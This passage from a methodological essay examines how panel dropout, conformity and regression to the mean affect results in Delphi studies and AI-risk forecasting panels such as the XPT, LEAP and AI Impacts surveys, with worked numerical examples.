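| Prostate cancer | 174 | 9% | 9 | 13 |

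Fish and colleagues attribute the increase to the changed scores. That is plausible, since many people changed them, but the article does not report a round 1 count for only the people who stayed, so some of the increase could come from the change in who was answering. The prostate cancer survey lost the fewest people and gained the most outcomes, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dropout were driving the rise. This is only weak evidence against a dropout effect, because there were just three surveys, and they also differed in their questions and in the time between rounds.

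A randomised experiment also failed to find the extra agreement that dropout is supposed to produce. In *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021) divided 376 patients and experts on an inflammatory disease of the spine into two groups. They invited everyone in the first group to all three rounds, but stopped inviting anyone in the second group who missed a round. In round 3, 61% of the first group and 46% of the second took part.

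The more depleted group approved one fewer of the 12 candidate outcomes than the fuller group, whereas it should have approved more if losing people creates false consensus. To pass, an outcome needed at least 70% of participants to rate it critical and no more than 15% to rate it unimportant. The groups differed on one outcome, which 73% of the fuller group and 61% of the depleted group rated critical, a gap that could be due to chance. Boel and colleagues recommend inviting everyone to every round, partly to reduce false consensus. They may be right, but their results don't show that the stricter invitation policy caused any false consensus. The experiment is also weak evidence about panels that lose one side of a heated debate, since the groups' average ratings were very similar from the start.

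Another way to study stayers is to measure how consistent each person's answers are between rounds. Holey and colleagues asked their students to rank the eight statements by importance in every round and calculated a weighted kappa for each statement. Kappa is 1 when people give the same ranks twice and about 0 when their ranks match no better than chance would produce. It was higher between rounds 2 and 3 than between rounds 1 and 2 for five of the eight statements, which suggests that opinions were settling. Because kappa compares people with their own earlier answers, it doesn't count a change in membership as a change in opinion. However, stable opinions can still differ widely, as they would if an AI forecasting panel stayed split between 1% and 60% in every round.

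### Conformity and regression to the mean

Even if the revision part of the split is large, some panelists may have conformed, moving towards the group's answer simply because it was the group's answer and not because good arguments persuaded them. Conformity changes individual answers, so organisers can distinguish it from dropout by looking only at stayers. It is harder to distinguish from learning, because someone who moves from 30% to 15% after seeing a median of 10% may have given in or may have reasonably decided that the others knew something.

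Fish and colleagues asked participants why they had changed their scores and could classify 2,068 of the reasons. The most common, at 23%, was having had time to reflect. Another 21% involved trying to see the matter from someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly one in seven of all the classified reasons, mentioned other participants' scores. That share may understate conformity, because people do not always know what influenced them and may not want to admit that they followed others.

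Experiments that vary the feedback are more informative. Fish and colleagues describe a trial by Brookes and colleagues in which slightly more outcomes reached consensus when participants saw each stakeholder group's scores separately than when they saw pooled scores. Another trial, by MacLennan and colleagues, found no detectable difference between three kinds of feedback. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback and measured dropout, opinion change and the rise in agreement separately. This is a useful model for AI studies, because feedback could increase agreement either by changing people's minds or by leading some of them to drop out.

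Regression to the mean can look like conformity even when panelists see no feedback. A forecast partly reflects a person's settled view and partly reflects passing influences such as mood, wording or recent news. These influences raised some of the very high forecasts in round 1, and the people who gave them will tend to go lower in round 2. If answers in the two rounds have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, a panelist's expected distance from the mean in round 2 is 0.7 times their distance in round 1. The panelist at 50% in the example was 33 points above the mean of 17%, so their expected forecast in round 2 is about 40%.

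Regression to the mean does not by itself narrow the whole panel's answers. Some outliers move inward, but other panelists move outward by chance, so the overall spread stays about the same unless answers become less erratic in later rounds. Regression is therefore mainly a problem when researchers pick out the round 1 outliers and report that they moved towards the group. A control group that answers twice without seeing anyone else's answers would show how much of that movement would have happened anyway.

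Regression should be weaker in studies that remind panelists of their own previous forecasts. Meijering and Tobi (2018) tested this kind of reminder in *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* by randomly choosing which experts saw their earlier ratings. They measured how far each expert moved towards the group and whether the group's agreement increased.

Regression to the mean can also distort the split between composition and revision. Suppose a panel's round 1 forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points, and many outliers leave because of the answers they gave, which leaves stayers whose round 1 standard deviation is only 5. Some of the stayers were near the middle by luck, so their answers will tend to spread out in round 2. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, with a correlation of 0.7 between rounds and no feedback, the stayers' standard deviation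 will rise to about 8. The composition part is then 5 points and the revision part is −3, as if the stayers had moved apart, although nobody's settled view has changed. Without dropout the standard deviation would have stayed at 10, so dropout narrowed the final answers by only 2 points.

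## Dropout in forecasting tournaments, and the 2022 existential risk tournament

Forecasting tournaments keep score, which Delphi studies mostly don't, so participants who find that they are doing badly may drop out. The remaining forecasters would then be more accurate on average than the original group, even if nobody had improved.

### Do the better forecasters stay?

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, competed in a US government tournament on forecasting world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made for the project over three years. A dropout rate can't be calculated from those totals, because someone who quit after a month counts the same as someone who stayed for all three years. To complete a year, a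 forecaster had to stay to the end and make at least 25 forecasts. Each year lasted about nine months, so an average of fewer than three forecasts a month was enough.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later contest with the same sponsor, required participants to make at least five forecasts a week. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,085 people worked on the contest's 398 questions over eight months. In one experiment, the organisers randomly assigned 547 participants to one of three versions of the website. One version showed historical data, another added a computer model's forecast, and the third let people adjust the model. Random assignment should have made the three groups equally skilled at the start, but dropout could have changed that. If the most complicated version drove away weaker forecasters, its remaining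 users would look more accurate even if the model had helped nobody.

Some other contests do show who left. In *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025), 66 teams took part and only 24 finished. Teams typically dropped out after performing poorly in the early stages, which partly answers Rowe and Wright's question about whether the people who leave are the worst panelists.

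*The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) found a much weaker link, with only a minor correlation between a team's number of submissions and its performance. The 226 teams could submit forecasts at 12 points, but only 64 did so more than six times, and 39 submitted only once, at the start. Some teams joined late, so a low count does not always mean that a team gave up.

Poor scores cannot explain every early exit either. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a 13-week exercise with 90 participants. Most left after one submission, probably before they had learned much about their accuracy. Only two people forecast in all 13 weeks, and one of them was on the research team.

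The difference between these contests matters for AI forecasting. Participants in a tournament on next month's election can learn how they are doing, but nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 while the tournament is running. Bad scores are therefore unlikely to make people leave such a tournament, and they more likely leave because of the workload or because they lose interest.

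### The XPT's four stages and 111 finishers

The XPT brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change and long-run risks in general. The organisers wanted each side to explain its forecasts and try to persuade the other.

In the first stage, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, first with members of their own group and later with members of both groups. Each team wrote a wiki setting out the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. In the fourth stage, participants gave their final forecasts.

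The 2022 tournament resembled a Delphi study, but participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and they saw one another's forecasts and reasons earlier than Delphi panelists often do.

The tournament started with 169 people, and 111 completed all four stages.

| | Started | Completed all four stages | Did not | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 17 | 19% |
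| Experts | 80 | 39 | 41 | 51% |
| Everyone | 169 | 111 | 58 | 34% |

The starting numbers are well documented, although some online accounts swap the 80 and the 89. The numbers of finishers are less certain because they come from a footnote in the tournament's 2025 journal article as reproduced in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified, AI-generated comparison of that article with the 2023 working paper. *Deep Analysis* also quotes the working paper as putting attrition at roughly 34%, which fits 111 finishers out of 169.

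Better evidence comes from two surveys about dangerous pathogens that the organisers ran, one before the tournament and one after. They kept these questions out of the main discussions to avoid spreading hazardous information. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, and 73 superforecasters and 7 experts completed the second. The losses were 18% for superforecasters and 50% for experts, close to the rates in the table.

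The second survey included 73 superforecasters (77 according to a table in the same post), one more than the 72 who reportedly completed every stage. If the figures of 73 and 72 are both right, at least one superforecaster missed a stage but was still taking part at the end. The 58 people in the table may therefore include a few who skipped a stage as well as those who left for good.

### How the mix changed

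Because experts left at a much higher rate, superforecasters rose from 53% of the panel to 65%. This matters when combining the two groups into a single forecast, because they disagreed strongly about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a blog post on the results, gives the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% and the superforecasters' as 0.4%.

Suppose that every expert answered 3%, every superforecaster answered 0.4%, and nobody ever changed their answer. The pooled mean would be:

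at the start: 0.527 × 0.4 + 0.473 × 3 ≈ 1.63%

at the end: 0.649 × 0.4 + 0.351 × 3 ≈ 1.31%

The change in membership alone lowers the pooled forecast by about a fifth. The drop equals the change in the superforecasters' share (12 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between the groups' forecasts (2.6 points).

A pooled median can be even more sensitive, because superforecasters were only a slight majority at the start. If every superforecaster had given a lower answer than every expert, the pooled median would have started at about the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' answers and dropped to about the 77th by the end. The real groups overlapped, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

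The institute mostly avoids this problem by reporting a separate median for each group, but a group's median can still shift if its makeup changes. The 80 experts included 32 AI specialists. If these had left at a different rate from the climate or nuclear specialists, the median for all experts could have moved even if nobody had changed their mind.

The changed mix may also have affected accuracy. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them, except on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, including a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and AI experts had given 24.6%. A pooled forecast that gave superforecasters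 more weight would have been less accurate on those questions.

The same analysis found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. So even if the XPT lost its weaker forecasters, as the energy contest did, that alone should not have raised or lowered its extinction forecasts.

### A third of the panel left, but the two sides did not agree

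Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views". So a panel can lose a third of its members without appearing to reach agreement.

The invented panel of twelve in the previous section also lost a third of its members, but they were its outliers. The XPT lost people mainly from one of two opposing groups. If the experts who left were typical of the experts, their departure reduced the number of people with higher estimates but didn't change the gap between the groups.

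The pooled spread would hardly have changed either. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, the standard deviation of the whole panel is:

standard deviation = gap × √(share of superforecasters × share of experts)

With a gap of 2.6 points, the standard deviation is 1.30 points at the start and 1.24 at the end, a fall of less than 5%. One-sided dropout narrows the spread sharply only when one side has almost disappeared. If superforecasters had made up 95% of the final panel, the standard deviation would have been about 0.57.

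The XPT is thus a good counterexample to the claim that dropout always produces agreement, but dropout may still have affected its results. Only 39 of the 80 experts finished, so their answers put no limit on what the median of all 80 would have been. If the other 41 would all have answered higher than every finisher, the median would have been among the missing answers.

The superforecasters' median is much less sensitive to dropout. Whatever the 17 missing superforecasters would have answered, the median of all 89 would have been between the 28th and 45th lowest of the 72 finishers' answers.

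For the pathogen questions, the institute checked whether dropout explained the changes between the two surveys. Williams reports that the changes she describes also appear among the people who completed both. Engelberg and colleagues recommended this kind of fixed-panel comparison for economic forecasts. The comparison rules out differences in who responded as the explanation for those changes, but it includes at most seven biorisk experts.

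The lack of agreement may have causes other than dropout. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. In a passage that *Deep Analysis* reproduces, they also wonder whether removing anonymity was a mistake, since people change their minds more easily when they have not taken a public position.

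### Were the remaining experts unusually open to strange ideas?

In an online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that the gap between experts and superforecasters might partly reflect who was willing to take part. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is a familiar hobby for superforecasters but an odd choice for experts with demanding jobs, and the reader took the 51% loss as a sign that many experts had come to doubt that choice. On this view, the experts who took part would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

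This combines selection when people decided whether to join with selection through dropout. There is direct evidence that the first produced an unusual group. The call for participants, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, went out on a forum for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. In a survey of the participants, 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risks. Such people might be more worried than other experts in their fields. But this selection had already happened by the first stage, so it is not an effect of dropout.

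The other kind of selection happened during the tournament, and the evidence about it is weak. Experts dropped out more often than superforecasters, but the dropout rates do not show whether the experts who left were less open or less worried about AI than those who stayed. Experts may have had less free time.

If openness makes experts both more likely to stay and more worried about AI, the 41 who left should have given lower forecasts of AI risk in the first stage than the 39 who stayed. The Forecasting Research Institute has put anonymised data and code from the tournament online, so outsiders should be able to check this, though nobody seems to have published the comparison.

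The comparison would have limited power. With groups of 41 and 39, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A difference of that size would shift the experts' average by about 0.3 standard deviations. Among the 32 AI specialists, the difference would need to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection, even if exactly half had left. The researcher should probably compare the logarithms of the forecasts, since otherwise a few very high answers could determine the result.

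Comparing the forecasts of leavers and stayers would be useful but would not settle the question of openness. If the two groups had given similar forecasts, dropout would be a less likely cause of the experts' high final forecasts, but the volunteers could still have been unusually open. If the leavers had been less worried, openness would be one of several possible explanations, because people who think AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to continue with a tournament about it, whatever their personality.

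Conscientiousness might have the opposite effect. In a much smaller follow-up study, described below, the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that AI sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and replied more readily to emails, and suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of that study proposed, much like the online reader, that the worried group might be more open to experience. The institute did not claim to have established either difference. But if conscientious people are more sceptical and also more likely to finish what they start, dropout would have left a less worried group of experts.

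The direction also matters for measuring convergence. Suppose the 41 experts who left had averaged 2% in the first stage and the 39 who stayed had averaged 4%, for an overall average of about 3%. If the stayers then listened to the superforecasters and came down to 3%, the published average would be 3% both before and after. The discussion would seem to have had no effect, although the stayers had lowered their forecasts by a quarter. These numbers are invented, but the public data could show whether anything like this happened.

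### Finishing without doing much

In online discussions after the results came out, some people who finished the XPT said they were not doing much by the end. One thought that declining effort and weak incentives had contributed to the lack of agreement. This participant wrote that by the time superforecasters and experts exchanged views, people had been working on the tournament for months, and the organisers no longer required forum posts as they had in the first team stage. The same person later added that other causes, such as biases on both sides, were probably stronger, and wondered whether team loyalty had made people stubborn.

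Another participant reported losing motivation and engaging less than they had wanted to, mostly because of the amount of work. One whom the organisers had apparently classed as a superforecaster said that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion and that its quality was poor, but someone else found that the best discussions came in the later stages. One person who kept going said they did so because they had made a commitment, believed in the value of forecasting, and wanted the money.

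These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to comment after they knew the tournament's results, so they can't show how common declining effort was. But together they indicate that the organisers scheduled the exchange between the two sides for a time when some participants were already tired.

If that was widespread, the 34% loss understates how much of the panel had stopped taking part in the discussion. It could also help explain why forecasts barely moved. Veugelers and colleagues warned that tired Delphi panelists may give in to the majority. But XPT participants could finish without agreeing with anyone, so the easiest option for a tired forecaster was to leave the old forecast unchanged.

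Researchers could test this with the tournament's records, which include millions of words exchanged by participants and thousands of forecasts. They could count how often each person posted and revised forecasts in each stage. If the participants who remained active moved no closer to the other side than those who became inactive, declining effort would be a poor explanation for the lack of agreement.

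### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The follow-up study is a less direct test. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

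For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", events whose outcomes would be known by about 2030 and would change one side's mind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, says that participants engaged for 25 to 100 hours each. This suggests that nobody left in the first week or two, although it is not a retention rate. The two groups could also summarise each other's arguments well, which would be hard if they had stopped paying attention.

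| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release. The institute concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

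Part of the fall from 25% to 20% may also be regression to the mean, since the institute chose people for their strong disagreement.

The collaboration's results make it harder to attribute the XPT's lack of agreement to dropout or fatigue. The collaboration was shorter than the XPT, its participants evidently kept working, and they could talk to one another directly, yet their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150 at the end. The institute counted their engagement as moderate evidence against the idea that disagreement persists because people do not engage.

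The comparison is limited, however, because the XPT's experts ranged from AI researchers to climate specialists, and many may have had less settled opinions than the 22 people recruited for their strong disagreement. An expert with a moderate view who left the XPT after the first stage might have been easier to persuade than anyone in the later study. In both studies, the side that was more worried about AI participated less. Experts were more likely than superforecasters to leave the XPT, and the concerned participants in the later study gave it less than half as much time as the sceptics did.

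## Dropout in AI panels that run for years

The XPT required four months of work from participants, while LEAP requires less at a time but runs much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents it as a three-year survey, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, expect it to "continue for many years".

The institute runs a survey, which it calls a wave, about once a month. In each wave it asks five or six forecasting questions and requests written reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. At 12 waves a year, that is about nine hours for an expert and 18 for a superforecaster.

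### How people join LEAP and miss waves

The panel consists of experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute listed prominent people in each field and, when too few replied, expanded the lists to about 4,000 names. It also let invitees recommend others, and asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

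Most of the people on the lists therefore never took part, and those who did were not typical of the group invited. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting the answers to match the invitees changed the results little. These imbalances come from refusals rather than dropout.

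A panelist who misses a survey isn't paid for it but apparently stays on the panel. New people can join late. In their account of the panel, Murphy and colleagues describe no limit on missed surveys and no scheme for replacing individual panelists who leave. An expert could presumably skip three waves and return for the fourth, so it isn't certain that anyone has dropped out until the study ends.

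Some panelists also answer only some of the questions in a wave. Several decline questions on which they have inside information, which is proper but removes the answers of some of the people closest to the subject.

After three waves, the institute had excluded two experts and 35 members of the public for low effort because they averaged under 15 minutes per survey and under 10 words per written reason. Because both tests use averages, they are more likely to catch people who always rushed than people whose effort declined. Someone who spent 40 minutes on the first survey, 10 on the second and 5 on the third would average 18 minutes and pass.

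### What the headcounts show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a full count of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. For wave 3, Murphy and colleagues give the percentage by which each group shrank, so the approximate numbers can be calculated.

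| Wave | Survey dates | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to August 2025 | at most 339 | at most 60 | at most about 1,400 |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | 277 | 58 | 1,022 |
| 3 | autumn 2025 | about 263 | about 56 | about 983 |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | at least 204 | not stated | not stated |
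| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The institute's posts announcing wave 4 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*), wave 9 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and wave 10 (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*) give median forecasts but not how many people made them. Waves 5 to 7 fell between December and April, and the institute published the first of them on 23 February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

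The stated panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public includes everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves. The wave 2 figures are lower by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively, but these gaps don't measure dropout, because the totals would also count anyone who first joined in wave 3.

At most 62 experts can have answered wave 1 and missed wave 2, because only 62 of the 339 were absent from wave 2. Suppose 22 of those 62 joined in wave 3 and another 15 skipped wave 2 but later returned. Then only 25 would have dropped out after wave 1. If everyone except those 22 had started in wave 1, the dropout rate would be 25 out of 317, or 8%, less than half the rate implied by the subtraction.

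Murphy and colleagues also write that expert completions fell by 23% from wave 1 to wave 2 and by 4% from wave 2 to wave 3. The 23% figure is inconsistent with their other counts. A 23% fall to 277 in wave 2 would mean that about 360 experts answered wave 1, more than the 339 who answered at least one wave. The two experts excluded for low effort are too few to explain the difference.

The percentages probably describe all three groups together. Wave 2 had 1,357 respondents, so a 23% fall would put wave 1 at about 1,760, which fits within a panel of about 1,800. The second percentage also fits, because the falls in each group combine to 4% overall, while the fall for experts alone is 5%. If this reading is correct, most of the early loss was among the public, and the experts' loss after wave 1 remains unpublished.

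Losses between waves 2 and 3 ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers. This difference hardly affects the combined expert forecast, because the institute weights the four professions equally. The losses would matter if the policy researchers who left held different views from those who stayed.

### The question that LEAP asked twice

Wave 8 repeated a question from wave 1 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by Nate Silver, a statistician and writer. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

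The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the change between its two waves only for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both.

| Mean expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some individual forecasts moved further than these averages, both up and down. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Among the experts who answered both waves, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

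Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership cannot have caused the rise. Dropout could otherwise plausibly have caused it. In wave 4, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on a test of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Few XPT participants could learn during the tournament that their long-run forecasts were wrong, but LEAP's panelists can find out within weeks. If those who had expected slow progress were embarrassed and left, the average forecast of the remaining panelists would rise even if none of them had changed their forecasts.

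In wave 1, experts on average gave a 32% chance that AI would reach at least level 9. The average among everyone who answered wave 8 was 35%, which the institute reports alongside the matched results. The two groups only partly overlap, so these averages alone don't show how much of the three-point rise came from experts revising their forecasts and how much came from changes in who answered.

The matched figures also show the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages falling from 0.36 levels to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters moved up. In the XPT the two groups hardly moved, though its questions were about catastrophe and its experts came from many fields. The gap in LEAP narrowed because people who stayed revised their answers, although both groups could have read the first results, which the institute had published in November 2025.

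How well these people represent the wave 1 panel depends on how many were missing. Wave 1 had at most 399 experts and superforecasters, so at least 66% of them answered wave 8, about nine months later. Among experts alone, the figure is at least 60%, even if all 60 superforecasters answered both times. These minimums are encouraging for a monthly survey. But if 40% of the wave 1 experts were missing, an average fall of only 0.3 levels in their forecasts would cancel out the rise among those who stayed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the matched comparison cannot rule it out. The institute could at least compare the wave 1 forecasts of people who did and did not answer wave 8.

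### Forecasts of what the panel will say

In most surveys dropout affects only the forecasts, but in LEAP it can also affect the outcomes being forecast, because some questions resolve based on panelists' future answers.

In wave 1, panelists forecast whether LEAP panelists would describe AI progress at the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. One wave 2 question asked what percentage of LEAP's expert panelists would agree, by the end of 2030, that various weaknesses, such as making up information, were serious limitations of the best AI systems. Murphy and colleagues also plan to have panelists estimate the true value for other questions if no reliable data exist on the resolution date.

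The most prominent example is wave 8's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

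Suppose 48 of a panel's 100 members would agree that a milestone has been reached. Twenty members then leave, only four of whom would have agreed.

| | Would agree | Would not agree | Share who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Leavers | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Stayers | 44 | 36 | 55% |

A question that required a majority would resolve "no" with the original panel and "yes" with the remaining one, even though nobody has changed their mind and AI systems are no more capable than before.

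The result changes whenever seven or fewer of the 20 leavers would have agreed. If panelists left at random, an average of 9.6 leavers would have agreed, but the number would be seven or fewer about 15% of the time, so even random dropout can change the result of a close vote. The more lopsided loss in the table would rarely happen by chance, since the probability of four or fewer is below 1 in 200. Dropout is much less likely to change the result when the vote is not close. If only 30 of the original 100 panelists would have agreed, losing 20 who disagreed would raise the share to just 37.5%.

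The AGI question's long horizon adds a further difficulty. If AGI arrives around 2050, few of today's panelists are likely to be answering LEAP surveys by then, and a three-year panel would have closed in 2028. The outcome would depend on whom the institute had recruited in the meantime and whether the public had a vote. The question refers to "LEAP panelists", not only experts, and the public made up three-quarters of the respondents in wave 2. If every respondent counted equally, heavy dropout among the public would give the experts more influence over the outcome.

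This also affects today's forecasts. LEAP awards prizes for accuracy, so a panelist who expects sceptics to drop out has a reason to forecast an earlier date for majority agreement, whatever they think about AI. The institute could limit the problem by specifying, when it asks the question, who will vote, for example everyone who answered that wave, and later asking those who have left to vote too. This would work for a vote in 2030 but not for one in 2090.

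Readers have already misunderstood one of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers on slow, moderate and rapid progress as the probability of each scenario. It revised its report after critics objected that forecasting how panelists will vote is different from forecasting which scenario will happen.

### Returning to earlier respondents

Before LEAP, researchers had followed AI experts over time by resurveying people from earlier surveys. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted respondents to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and added new participants. Zach Stein-Perlman and Katja Grace also matched some of their 2022 respondents to answers from 2016. Murphy and colleagues found no other repeated samples of AI experts.

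When a survey includes both returning and new respondents, researchers can compare the two groups to check whether those who returned still resemble the field. A closed panel does not allow this comparison.

New respondents can help show whether the panelists who stayed are typical. Suppose 300 researchers answer a first survey and put human-level AI in 2060 on average. Three years later, 75 of them answer again. Their average was 2050 in the first survey and is still 2050. Someone who compared the two surveys' averages would report that researchers now expect human-level AI ten years sooner. If a group of new respondents gives an average of 2060, that suggests the 75 may not be typical.

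The warning is not conclusive, because the new respondents may differ for reasons unrelated to dropout. Machine learning grew quickly after 2016, so researchers recruited in 2019 may have been younger or have worked on different problems. Returning respondents can also be scarce. People who answered a one-off survey never agreed to answer another, and some of their email addresses will no longer work after three years. LEAP's monthly contact should reduce that kind of loss, but taking part is far more work for panelists.

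### Drawing a new sample each time

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, takes a simpler approach and invites a new sample for each edition. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

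The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, has moved a long way:

| Survey year | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Dropout cannot explain this trend, but a change in who publishes at the chosen venues or who replies to the invitation could account for some of it, including the 12-year fall between 2022 and 2023. Because nine in ten invitees don't reply, even a modest change in who does could move the median.

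The AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which it draws names. These researchers leave the sample without declining an invitation. Suppose company researchers expect an AI milestone in 2035 and academics expect it in 2050. If the companies' share of the sample falls from 40% to 20%, the average forecast moves from 2044 to 2047 without anyone changing their view.

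If company researchers do expect earlier dates, the real shift towards earlier dates may be larger than the published one. But the effect may well be small, because LEAP found only minor differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers.

Some people appear in more than one edition because active researchers publish often, and this overlap made the 2022 matching possible. If AI Impacts matched people across later editions in the same way, it could compare how their answers changed with how the whole sample's answers changed. This would be an inexpensive check on the movement since 2022, although people who answer twice are probably more interested in such surveys than most researchers.

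### How LEAP's losses compare

The Delphi studies of European AI governance by Ojanen and colleagues and of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues include enough detail to compare them with LEAP and the XPT.

| Study | Period | Started | Also answered at the end | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues | two rounds in 2024 | 22 | 12 | 45% |
| XPT | four months in 2022 | 169 | 111 | 34% |
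| Saeri and colleagues | three rounds in late 2025 | 272 | 214 | 21% |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | wave 1 to wave 8, about nine months | at most 399 | 264 | at most 34% |

LEAP lost no larger a share of its experts and superforecasters in nine months than the XPT did in four. Its short, separate surveys may be easier to keep up with than a tournament with team discussions, but the two studies also recruited different people and paid them differently. The figures also don't measure quite the same thing, because LEAP's 264 could have missed any of the waves in between, while the 214 experts in the risk study had to complete every round.

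Counts like these rarely reach the wider public. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a news report on the risk study, attributes the results to 272 experts from 37 countries. It mentions the three rounds, but not that 58 people missed at least one. It says the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. A reader would naturally assume that all 272 had assessed each risk, but no risk's results came from more than 163 people.

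## Keeping panelists: payment, workload and the right to return

Organisers who try to limit dropout may want panelists to stay enrolled, to keep doing the work, or to keep representing the original panel's range of views. A measure that helps with one aim can harm another.

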